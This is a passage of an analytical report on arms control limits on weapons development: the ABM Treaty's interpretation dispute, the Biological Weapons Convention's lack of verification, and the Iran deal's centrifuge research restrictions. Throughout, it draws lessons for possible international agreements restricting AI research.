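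| Mobile or in space, new physical principles | Allowed | Banned on the traditional reading, allowed on the broad one | Banned unless both sides amend the treaty |

The argument was about whether the United States could test devices such as lasers and particle beams in space.

### The case for the broad reading

Article II of the ABM Treaty defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, took this to mean that the treaty's ordinary rules covered only systems made of those three components. *Weighing the Evidence* (Holmes and Weinrod, 1987) argues that Agreed Statement D supports his reading, because the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement about future inventions if Articles II and V already covered them all.

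They also point out that Statement D restricts only deployment. The drafters wrote "develop, test, or deploy" in Article V, so they knew how to ban all three when they wanted to. The statement even refers to new systems being "created", which suggests that creating them would be allowed. This is a respectable argument, because lawyers normally assume that every clause in a treaty has an effect and that a change of wording is deliberate.

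Harbour answers that "currently" would be pointless in a closed list. The word makes sense only if an ABM system might one day consist of something else. Statement D also applies the phrase "ABM systems" to systems based on new principles, which would make no sense if the term covered only 1972 technology.

On the traditional reading, Statement D still has a purpose. Article V bans mobile and space-based systems but does not cover fixed ground-based lasers. The treaty let each side develop and test such lasers at its ranges, and Statement D made clear that neither could deploy them without an amendment. This also explains why the statement mentions only deployment. Holmes and Weinrod object that fixed lasers needed no clarification because the treaty already allowed their development, but this does not address whether a state could deploy them.

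Irish thinks both camps claimed too much for the wording. The drafters could easily have written that the definition covered any system "whether based on current or new" principles, but did not. He concludes that an unbiased reader would probably still favour the traditional reading, because a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could hardly ignore new technology. Rhinelander's point about the two countries' strengths is a stronger objection to the broad reading, which implies that the Soviet Union agreed to permanently restrict the technology it was good at while leaving the United States free to develop and test the technology in which it was ahead.

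If an agreement on AI research defines what it restricts by listing today's training methods, it may not cover new ones. A definition by function covers new methods, but the parties may then disagree about which ones serve that function.

### The Senate's record and the outcome in Congress

Both sides also looked for evidence in the 1972 hearings. Senator Margaret Chase Smith had asked Gerard Smith whether the treaty would affect work on a laser defence. He answered that research and development work was not prohibited, but that neither side could deploy such a system without an amendment. Supporters of the broad reading quoted this as proof that the treaty allowed work on new technology anywhere. Defenders of the traditional reading could reply that his answer was true of ground-based lasers, and that Gerard Smith's account of the point at which development began made no exception for new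 technology. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) argued that Senator Henry Jackson had drawn the same boundary in his questions to other witnesses, with wide freedom for research and firm limits on development and testing.

The administration then fell back on the argument that the treaty the Senate thought it had approved might differ from the one negotiators had agreed with the Soviet Union, and that only the negotiated version was binding. This turned a technical dispute into a constitutional one, because it would let a president act on a different interpretation of a treaty from the one an earlier president had given the Senate.

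Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whose views on arms were influential in both parties, published his own study of the record in March 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*, Sofaer admitted the next day that his review of the Senate's ratification record had been incomplete. The Democratic-controlled Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the reinterpretation in a 106-page report, described in the Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*.

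Congress settled the matter by restricting funding. By the end of 1987 it had passed an amendment by Nunn and Senator Carl Levin that barred funding for SDI tests other than those the Pentagon had described as complying with the traditional reading. In May 1988 the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on the condition that no later president could reinterpret that treaty in a way that contradicted what the administration's witnesses had told the Senate. The limit on testing in space survived because Congress had its own reasons to defend it, while the Soviet Union could only object.

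### What the limit did to the tests

Under the traditional reading, the Pentagon could still do some work on mobile or space-based defences, and it had thirteen such projects under way in early 1987. Officials said they could test a "subcomponent" or "adjunct" outside the laboratory because it could not do the job of a whole ABM component. One project, the Airborne Optical Adjunct, put infrared telescopes on a modified Boeing 767 to distinguish warheads from decoys. It could fly as long as it did not reach the performance a real missile defence would need.

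Holmes and Weinrod complained that such restrictions spoiled the experiments. A sensor in space was allowed to watch objects in orbit, but not to track a ballistic missile to guide an interceptor to it. Space-based rockets could not hit a strategic missile in a trial. Engineers could test parts separately but could not combine sensors and weapons in the air or in space to see whether the system worked. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board wrote in 1988 that no force acting on SDI was "more damaging or more insidious" than the argument over the two readings. Because these complaints came from people who wanted the programme to go faster, they are good evidence that the treaty was slowing it down.

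The broad reading might not have allowed all of these projects. Harbour says that both camps agreed the treaty banned testing interceptor missiles in space, because interceptor missiles existed in 1972. Holmes and Weinrod disagreed, arguing that an infrared-guided rocket that destroys a warhead by hitting it works on "other physical principles" than a radar-guided missile with a nuclear warhead. If a new sensor and a different way of destroying the target were enough to count as a new physical principle, almost any improved interceptor could have qualified.

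### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Their experts made rapid progress on cutting long-range weapons, and the two leaders then discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles, or even all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that SDI work stay in the laboratory. Reagan wanted freedom to test under the broad reading and a right to deploy the defence eventually. Neither explored a compromise, and the summit ended without an agreement.

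Gorbachev and Reagan both wanted to change the limits set in 1972. On the traditional reading, the treaty allowed the United States to test ground-based interceptors outdoors at its ranges in New Mexico and the Pacific. Gorbachev's proposal to confine all SDI work to laboratories would have stopped this, while Reagan's position would have allowed some tests in space that the treaty prohibited. If Irish was right about when the first projects would leave the research stage, the tests in dispute were still several years away, but each man had a reason not to wait. Gorbachev feared that the United States would use a defence to strike first without suffering retaliation, and Reagan believed that the laboratory limit would end the programme before anyone knew whether it could work.

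In April 1987 Gorbachev suggested that experts from both countries agree on a list of devices that neither could put into space during research, according to FAS. Such a list could have replaced the argument over "develop" with technical thresholds that engineers could measure. The two sides had set up a working group in Geneva that January to discuss what the treaty permitted, but it made no progress while the American government officially held to the broad reading. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the two sides agree on the ABM Treaty's meaning before concluding a treaty on long-range weapons. It warned, however, that it might leave the new treaty if the United States violated the ABM Treaty as traditionally read.

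### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The clearest violation of the ABM Treaty was a radar that used no exotic technology. In the summer of 1983 the United States announced that it had detected a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The site was deep inside the Soviet Union, although the treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the country's edge and face outward. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It offered to dismantle the radar in September 1989 and later acknowledged the violation.

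The radar was poorly suited to guiding interceptors, so the military danger was small. The political damage was greater, because the Reagan administration could cite the radar whenever critics accused it of undermining the treaty. The United States was open to a similar accusation, because it had built large new radars at Thule, in Greenland, and was building another at Fylingdales, in England, and neither site is on the edge of American territory.

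The treaty's negotiators restricted large radars so that violations would be found early, and American satellites did find the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have been used. But the Soviet Union agreed to take it down only after six years and a change of leadership in Moscow.

### Interceptor speeds and the 1997 agreements

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. American Patriot missiles had limited success against them, and interest grew in better defences against short- and medium-range missiles. The ABM Treaty did not restrict such defences unless they could also counter strategic missiles, but it set no numerical boundary between the two kinds of missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), the United States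 wanted to be sure that its new defences were legal, even if they had some theoretical ability against long-range missiles. Russia wanted to limit that ability because it feared that the United States might use the defences against its nuclear forces.

The negotiators settled on speed as the criterion. Warheads from longer-range missiles arrive at higher speeds, which gives an interceptor less time to reach them and so reduces the area it can defend. A warhead moving at 5 kilometres a second covers 100 kilometres in 20 seconds, and an interceptor flying at 3 kilometres a second can travel 60 kilometres in that time. If the warhead moves at 7 kilometres a second, about the speed of one from an intercontinental missile, the interceptor has about 14 seconds and can travel only 43 kilometres.

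Agreements signed on 26 September 1997 would have placed interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres a second outside the treaty's limits, as long as they were not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors would have had to respect the same target limits and could not have been based in space, but each country would have decided for itself whether they complied with the treaty.

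| Interceptor speed and base | Test target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km/s, on land | 4.8 km/s, range 3,000 km | Legal |
| 2.5 km/s, on land | 6 km/s, range 6,000 km | Test banned |
| 4.5 km/s, on a ship | 4.8 km/s, range 3,000 km | Each country judges for itself |
| 4.5 km/s, in space | 4.8 km/s, range 3,000 km | Banned |

Like the older rule on testing "in an ABM mode", the target limit could be checked, because radar can measure a target's speed and range. But an interceptor tested only against slower targets might still hit a faster one, especially with help from better sensors, so the limit reduced a state's confidence in its defence more than it reduced what the defence could do. The parties also did not settle the hardest cases, the fast interceptors that worried Russia most.

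Reaching the agreements had taken almost four years. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had to sign too, because the Soviet Union had broken up in 1991 and some of its radars and its missile defence test range were now outside Russia. Some members of Congress thought the agreements allowed too much defence, while others thought they would lead the United States to hold back its own programmes for fear of long disputes. The agreements had still not taken effect when the treaty ended.

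### Withdrawal, and what the treaty had held back

In January 2000 the Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could place up to 100 interceptors in Alaska to defend its whole territory against a small attack. Russia refused. President George W. Bush, who took office the following year, wanted to get rid of the treaty. In July 2001 Pentagon lawyers and officials identified three plans that could violate it: building a test site in Alaska, using ships' radars to track long-range targets, and combining ABM radars with other radars in one test.

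Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. He said leaving would let the United States do the research, testing and development needed to find out whether a defence could work. The treaty had always allowed research, but it did restrict testing. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and Russia abandoned the START II treaty on long-range weapons the next day.

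US actions after the withdrawal are a rough test of which programmes the treaty had been holding back. Within a day, the Pentagon announced that it would build silos for interceptors in Alaska by 2004 and begin deploying interceptors at sea in 2004 or 2005. These programmes were close to ready, and the treaty had directly blocked them. Space-based interceptors were not close to ready, and the United States still had none in orbit more than two decades later, so cost and technical difficulty had probably been stronger obstacles to them than Article V.

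The treaty's effect on the size of Soviet and American defences is harder to measure. Neither country built a nationwide system, and the Soviet Union never came near the 8,000 launchers that American intelligence had expected. But the Soviet programme seemed to be slowing before 1972, and the Senate had approved the first phase of the American system by a single vote. The treaty probably prevented a large build-up of defences mainly by removing each side's fear that the other was about to start one. It did not stop research, on which SDI spent about $20 billion up to 1990. Both countries also continued to expand their offensive forces by adding warheads to their missiles.

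The United States is now trying again to put interceptors in space. In May 2025 President Trump announced plans for a national missile defence called Golden Dome. It is meant to defend against rogue attacks and "decapitation" attacks, which target a country's leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). The space-based part could need thousands of interceptors (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). The Space Force has chosen Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and other companies to develop prototypes. It plans to fly them in 2027 (Jamison, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, 2026).

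Funding is now a more immediate constraint on Golden Dome than law. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a deep cut to the $17 billion the administration had requested for the programme (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director said that work was continuing with money from an earlier budget law (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The 2027 flights would have been illegal under the traditional reading of Article V. By Harbour's account, the broad reading would also have prohibited them if the interceptors were missiles of the kind that existed in 1972.

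## The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on development without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, bans developing biological weapons as well as producing and stockpiling them. Forbidden and permitted work look more alike under the BWC than under any other agreement that restricts weapons improvement. A scientist developing a vaccine and a scientist developing a weapon may grow the same organism with the same equipment, and neither has to cause an explosion or launch a missile that other countries could detect.

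### A prohibition based on purpose

Article I of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (text from the U.S. Department of State) commits states never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes.

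Article I does not mention research, and the convention does not say where research ends and development begins. The ABM Treaty's negotiators could draw that line at the first field test, which outsiders could see. Biologists can go from early research to a usable weapon without any comparably visible step.

Under Article I, whether a laboratory may hold an organism depends on its purpose, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion. If two laboratories hold the same amount of the same organism, one to test a vaccine and the other to fill bombs, only the second violates the article, even though their inventories would match. Quantity still counts as evidence, because a government would struggle to justify a stock far larger than its vaccine work needs.

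Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, points out in CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) that the criterion covers organisms and toxins nobody has yet discovered. The convention therefore avoids the kind of argument that arose over whether the ABM Treaty's definition covered lasers. But an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory's staff intend to do. The exception for protective work makes this harder, because scientists working on defenses against a weapon may need to study what it could do. Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI research aimed at recursive self-improvement would also have to judge intentions.

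### Why the negotiators left out inspections

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969. Feakes (2023), in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, quotes the British representative, who told the other negotiators that verification in the usual sense "is simply not possible". He said that the agents were generally indistinguishable from those needed for medicine, and that a state could secretly make a militarily significant quantity in a building the size of a small house or large garage.

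Governments accepted a ban without inspection partly because giving up biological weapons seemed less risky than giving up chemical weapons. Many states kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them, and the United States argued that these states would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. President Nixon had unconditionally renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and confined the American programme to defensive research, so the treaty required little further change from the United States. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty covering both kinds of weapon until March 1971, when it accepted a separate one for biological weapons.

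The convention makes each state responsible for its own compliance. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may open an investigation. As a permanent member of the council, the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it considered the controls inadequate.

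The convention took effect in March 1975, after the required 22 governments had ratified it, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. This requirement was much easier to meet than that of the later test ban treaty, which 44 named countries must ratify. The negotiators had obtained a broad ban quickly by leaving out inspection provisions, which they did not know how to write.

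### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union violated the convention from the start. In the early 1970s its leaders expanded their biological weapons programme and placed much of the new work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose civilian role in medicine served as cover. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

The first strong public clue to the Soviet programme came in April 1979, when an accident caused an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. The United States suspected a leak, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The outbreak drew attention to one site but revealed little about the rest of the programme. Western governments learned its scale only in 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, when Vladimir Pasechnik,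 the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that offensive work had taken place at Sverdlovsk, but Russian diplomats later returned to the tainted meat story.

Schaper argued that outsiders can infer a state's aims from the equipment it buys for large, centrally organised research. The Soviet biological weapons programme fit that description, but much of its equipment also suited civilian work. The verification methods that had worked for explosions, missiles and nuclear material each relied on a feature that biological work lacks.

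| Method | What it depends on | Difficulty with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Distant sensors | A large explosion or a flight test | Much of the development can take place indoors |
| Lists of relevant facilities | A limited number of recognisable plants | Thousands of ordinary laboratories could do the work |
| Accounting for materials | Quantities that stay the same unless someone moves or uses them | Living organisms reproduce and die |
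| On-site inspection | Visible differences between legal and illegal work | Vaccine and defence work may look the same |

Guthrie's *The WG6 halfway point and setting the scene for compliance and verification* (CBW Events, 2025) describes an accounting difficulty peculiar to living things. If a nuclear plant receives 100 kilograms of uranium and can account for only 95, inspectors know to look for the other five. A similar gap in a biological laboratory's records may mean only that some organisms died. Even a laboratory with perfect records might have sent a tiny sample elsewhere, and ten doublings would make that sample about a thousand times larger.

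### The attempt to add a verification protocol

The parties tried to make up for the missing inspections in stages. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year about their biological activities. Experts then examined 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, including satellite surveillance, interviews and sampling. They concluded that some would increase confidence in compliance, which is a weaker claim than saying they could detect violations. By then the revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes had increased support for a stronger treaty, and in 1995 negotiators began work on a binding protocol.

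Their working draft eventually contained 1,100 pairs of square brackets, which marked disputed wording. In April 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, replaced it with his own compromise. Under it, states would have declared certain facilities each year. Inspectors would have visited some at random and asked for clarification when a declaration seemed wrong. They could also have investigated a suspected violation, at a facility or in the field. A new international organisation would have run the system.

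On 25 July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the protocol text, even with changes. His speech, the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), compared biology with the chemical industry. Companies make the main ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of recognisable plants, so the Chemical Weapons Convention could require states to declare all of them. An undeclared plant would be suspicious in itself. By contrast, the United States alone had thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of facilities relevant to biological weapons, and the list changed frequently.

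The protocol would therefore have covered a small sample of the relevant facilities, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant laboratories and declares 100 of them, and inspectors visit 20 a year. If an illegal laboratory is as likely as any other to be on the list, its chance of a visit in a given year is 1 in 500. If the government puts the illegal work in a laboratory it does not have to declare, random visits will never reach it. Mahley added that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate or complete information.

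He also objected that visits would put secrets at risk. A factory's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it keeps costs down. A company that hid this information from inspectors might look guilty, and a competitor could exploit the suspicion. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and Mahley said that declaring all of it would endanger national security.

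*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, by the British academics Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had just backed Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement. It argues that inspections did not have to catch every violator to be useful. Together with export controls, medical defences and the threat of punishment, inspections could persuade a government that biological weapons were not worth the risk.

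That November a senior American official, John Bolton, said that violators would never declare their secret programmes and that the protocol would give them a "safe harbor". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, replied that no one could expect a violator to declare an illegal programme under any treaty, and that the same complaint applied to the convention itself, which the United States supported. They thought that violators would probably refuse to join the protocol because joining would increase their risk of exposure. Inspectors could not have visited states that stayed out, but a refusal to join would have been a warning. They also noted that the United States accused other parties of cheating but had not used the convention's existing procedures against them. Cuba had used one of those procedures in 1997 to pursue an accusation against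 the United States.

Mahley argued convincingly that random visits were a poor way to find secret laboratories, but his case was weaker against investigations, which would start from a specific suspicion. If outsiders had been entitled to investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1979, they could have interviewed doctors and tested the story about tainted meat while the evidence was fresh. Inspectors could likewise have used a defector's report to choose which of thousands of buildings to visit.

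Russia tried to restrict this part of the protocol. Ward reports that Russia first wanted only the Security Council, where it had a veto, to authorise investigations. It later proposed excluding evidence from defectors, and it opposed investigating suspicious outbreaks. Russia also wanted to replace the test of purpose with definitions and permitted quantities. A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had violated the convention because it did not know what the words meant. A numerical threshold would have been easier to check, but a laboratory could have stayed below it while doing weapons work and kept enough agent to grow a larger stock later.

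Ward infers that Russia was protecting a continuing weapons programme. He also argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because every participant had a veto and Iran, China and others were demanding an end to some export controls. Both sets of demands were serious obstacles, but after the American announcement nobody could find out whether the other governments would have compromised. Brugger reported in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* that in December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process altogether, and the conference reviewing the convention broke up in an uproar.

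### What the ban achieved without inspectors

The convention now has 189 parties, and the UN's disarmament office credits it with a strong norm against biological weapons (UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*). In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie also credits it with a major part in preventing the wide spread of these weapons that many commentators had feared. It is hard to tell how much the convention itself contributed, because Nixon gave up the American weapons before there was a treaty, and other governments may have seen little military use for them.

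The Soviet Union, the convention's main violator, could have withdrawn with three months' notice but instead stayed in and lied, which is some evidence that the norm mattered. The norm also made biological weapons less useful even to a state willing to cheat, because a government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from improving its weapons for nearly two decades. Secrecy would be a smaller handicap for a government or company that broke a ban on AI research, because it could use a better model without telling anyone.

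### The talks in 2025 and 2026

After 2001 the parties did not discuss verification in detail for more than twenty years. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its seven topics. The group broadly agrees that another working group should study verification after the next review conference, in 2027, but governments are still negotiating what that later group should discuss.

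In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group consider only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. Other governments wanted it to cover more of the convention, and some wanted to include the promise of cooperation in peaceful biology. Governments have also argued over whether to describe possible verification measures as legally binding.

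The working group had hoped to finish its report in December 2025, but its session that month ended with only about half of the draft agreed, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, including passages accepted only informally. No government is committed to any passage unless all governments accept the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without an agreement the process could collapse and years of work could be lost. The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026.

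In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, 2025). Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman endorsed the idea. American officials held an event about the proposal in Geneva that December but left many aspects of it unresolved.

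Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help governments collect and compare information but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to. Software might detect, for example, that a vaccine plant buys far more supplies than its output requires. Inspectors would still need permission to enter the plant, and would then have to work out what the extra supplies were for.

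## The Iran nuclear deal's limits on centrifuge research

Iran concluded the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Both sides accepted limits in the Soviet-American treaties, but under the JCPOA only Iran limited its programme, and the others lifted economic sanctions in return. Inspectors could enter the buildings where the restricted research took place and count the centrifuges being tested. Governments had not accepted that kind of access in the agreements on missiles, missile defences or biological weapons.

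Iran has always said its nuclear programme is peaceful, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons programme until 2003. The dispute was hard to settle because the centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs.

### What a better centrifuge changes

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. To enrich uranium, engineers turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge, where a tube called a rotor spins very fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas near the centre contains slightly more uranium-235.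 Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link a hundred or more in a "cascade", in which each stage passes its enriched gas on to the next.

A longer or faster rotor separates more uranium, but it is more likely to break apart. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) traces how Iranian engineers dealt with this problem. Their first model, the IR-1, was based on a design that the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole from the European company Urenco. Its aluminium rotor tubes are joined by bellows, flexible joints that let the assembly bend slightly as it gains speed. Later models have wider rotors, probably made of carbon fibre, which is lighter and stronger than aluminium.

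The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) puts their combined output at about 4,500 to 5,060 separative work units (SWU, a measure of enrichment effort) a year. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, estimated in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015) that making one bomb's worth of enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. The permitted machines would have needed about a year to do this.

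The Institute expected an IR-6, one of Iran's newer centrifuge models, to produce about 6.5 separative work units (SWU) a year in a full cascade. The table uses that figure for the IR-6, 4 SWU for the intermediate IR-2m and 1 SWU for the IR-1.

| | IR-1 | IR-2m | IR-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output of one machine | 1 SWU | 4 SWU | 6.5 SWU |
| Machines needed for 5,060 SWU a year | 5,060 | 1,265 | about 780 |
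| Floor space at one square metre per machine | 5,060 m² | 1,265 m² | about 780 m² |
| Time for 5,060 machines to do 5,000 SWU | about 12 months | about 3 months | under 2 months |

About 780 IR-6s could fit in a space the size of three tennis courts and do the work of all the permitted IR-1s. A better centrifuge thus shortens the time to a bomb and makes a secret plant easier to hide. Iran built its Fordow plant, which was secret until 2009, to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. Lincy and Milhollin (2025) calculate in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* that 3,000 IR-6s could produce enough uranium for a bomb in two and a half months. At the output they give for the IR-1, 3,000 IR-1s would need about 20 months. They assume 4,000 SWU per bomb, compared with Heinonen's 5,000, because their bomb uses less uranium.

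The time needed to make enough uranium for a bomb also depends heavily on the starting material. According to the Washington Institute, making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 170 SWU from natural uranium but only 63 from uranium enriched to 3.67%. The 27 kilograms that Heinonen counts as one bomb's worth would therefore take about 4,600 or 1,700 SWU. With a large stock of 3.67% uranium, the 5,060 IR-1s could have made that amount in about four months. The deal therefore capped the stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 202 kilograms of uranium. On the same assumptions, one bomb would take about 740 kilograms of 3.67% uranium, so the permitted stock was little more than a quarter of what Iran would have needed.

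In Iran's case, analysts used "breakout time" to mean the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would take longer. Heinonen pointed out that breakout time has to cover both detecting a violation and responding to it. If Iran hid its work, he thought that analysing samples would take at least two months and checking the result another month. That would leave other governments at most nine months to respond if the breakout time were a year, and at most one month if it were four months. He called research on advanced centrifuges perhaps the most important factor in whether a one-year breakout time could last.

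### Which machines Iran could test

The limits are in the deal's *Annex I*, available from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for 15 years, and it put about two-thirds of its roughly 19,500 centrifuges into storage. For 10 years it could test only the listed models, in the numbers below. The sizes of the early IR-6 and IR-8 cascades come from a research plan that Iran submitted to the IAEA, not from the annex. The Associated Press obtained the plan, and the Institute quoted it.

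| Model | Spinning tests without uranium | Tests with uranium until year 8½ | Tests with uranium from year 8½ to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m, IR-6s, IR-7 | Up to two single machines of each | None | None |
| IR-4 | Up to two single machines | One machine and a cascade of up to 10 | The same |
| IR-5 | Up to two single machines | One machine | The same |
| IR-6 | Up to two single machines | Single machines, then cascades of "roughly 10" and "roughly 20" | Cascades of up to 30 |
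| IR-8 | Up to two single machines | One machine, then 3, "roughly 10" and "roughly 20" | Cascades of up to 30 |

Cascade size mattered because engineers learn things from a larger cascade that they can't learn from a smaller one. The IR-2m and IR-4 had performed better alone or in small groups than in full cascades, so engineers could not reliably predict a plant's output from a test of ten machines. Before the deal, Iran had been running one cascade of 164 IR-2ms and another of 164 IR-4s, and it had to take both apart.

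Iran also had to do its research without accumulating enriched uranium. In the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, welded pipes recombined the enriched gas with the depleted gas, which returned the uranium to its natural composition. Engineers could measure how well a machine performed but could not keep the enriched uranium. The agreements on missiles and test explosions had not tried to separate research from production in this way.

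The annex separated research from development at the first working prototype. Iranian scientists could design new centrifuges and simulate them on computers, including at universities. But Iran needed approval from the Joint Commission, a body of the deal's eight participants, to build a new centrifuge and spin it, even without uranium. The ABM Treaty's negotiators had left all laboratory work unrestricted because satellites could not detect it. The JCPOA's negotiators could restrict indoor tests because they had inspectors, but they did not restrict design work on computers.

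The deal also barred Iran for 10 years from working on other ways of separating uranium, such as lasers. The participants were also to agree on a procedure for measuring the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4. According to the chapter *3. Uranium* in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, any significant improvement in the IR-1 would have put Iran over the limit even if it kept the same 5,060 machines.

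The restrictions would then have loosened in steps. At the end of year 8, Iran could start making up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors. After year 10 it could make complete machines at the same rate and start replacing its IR-1s with IR-2ms or IR-4s. For those replacements, the research plan set a cap that depended on quality. If each IR-4 produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could install 3,500. If each produced 5 SWU or more, it could install 2,500, and for outputs in between the number would fall as the output rose. Both ends of the scale give about the same total:

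3,500 × 3.6 = 12,600 SWU a year

2,500 × 5 = 12,500 SWU a year

The Institute noticed that the cap stopped adjusting above 5 SWU. If Iran raised the IR-4's output to 6 SWU, it could still install 2,500 of them and reach 15,000 SWU a year. Even so, the formula is a rare example of a limit on numbers that tightens as the technology improves. A cap on AI chips could work similarly if the parties agreed on how to measure algorithmic progress, which would be much harder to measure than a centrifuge's output.

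### Tracking the parts

The deal restricted Iran's uranium enrichment to Natanz for 15 years, and inspectors could request access there every day. Iran had to use the pilot plant at Natanz to test centrifuges with uranium, but it could also run mechanical tests at one research centre in Tehran. Inspectors used seals that reported electronically whether anyone had opened them, and instruments that measured enrichment levels continuously. The IAEA also monitored the stored centrifuges, so it could have quickly detected an attempt to reinstall them.

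A secret plant would not have been on the list of sites, and Iran had a record of building them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), Iran had failed to declare three of its four enrichment sites as IAEA rules required. The negotiators therefore tried to have the whole supply chain monitored. A hidden plant would need uranium, so the IAEA was to monitor uranium from the ore stage onward for 25 years. It would also need centrifuge rotors and bellows, which require special materials and machinery. For 20 years, Iran was to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows and report any changes. Inspectors could count and number the parts and monitor the machines used to make them.

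To avoid this tracking, Iran would have needed a secret source of uranium and a secret rotor workshop as well as a secret plant. Each additional site would have increased the chance of discovery. However, the tracking covered only a few critical centrifuge parts. *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* (Albright, 2017) warned that Iran might be making other parts in large numbers, which would have let it build centrifuges faster after leaving the deal.

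If the IAEA suspected activity at an undeclared site, it could ask for access, including to military sites. Iran had 14 days to reach an arrangement with the agency. The Joint Commission then had 7 days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had 3 more to comply, for a total of 24 days. A decision needed the votes of five of the commission's eight members, so the United States, the European Union and the three European governments could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics wanted access "anytime, anywhere". A 24-day delay would matter little for a large enrichment hall, because uranium traces are hard to remove, but it might be long enough to empty a small workshop that had never handled uranium.

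### Section T and computer models of a bomb

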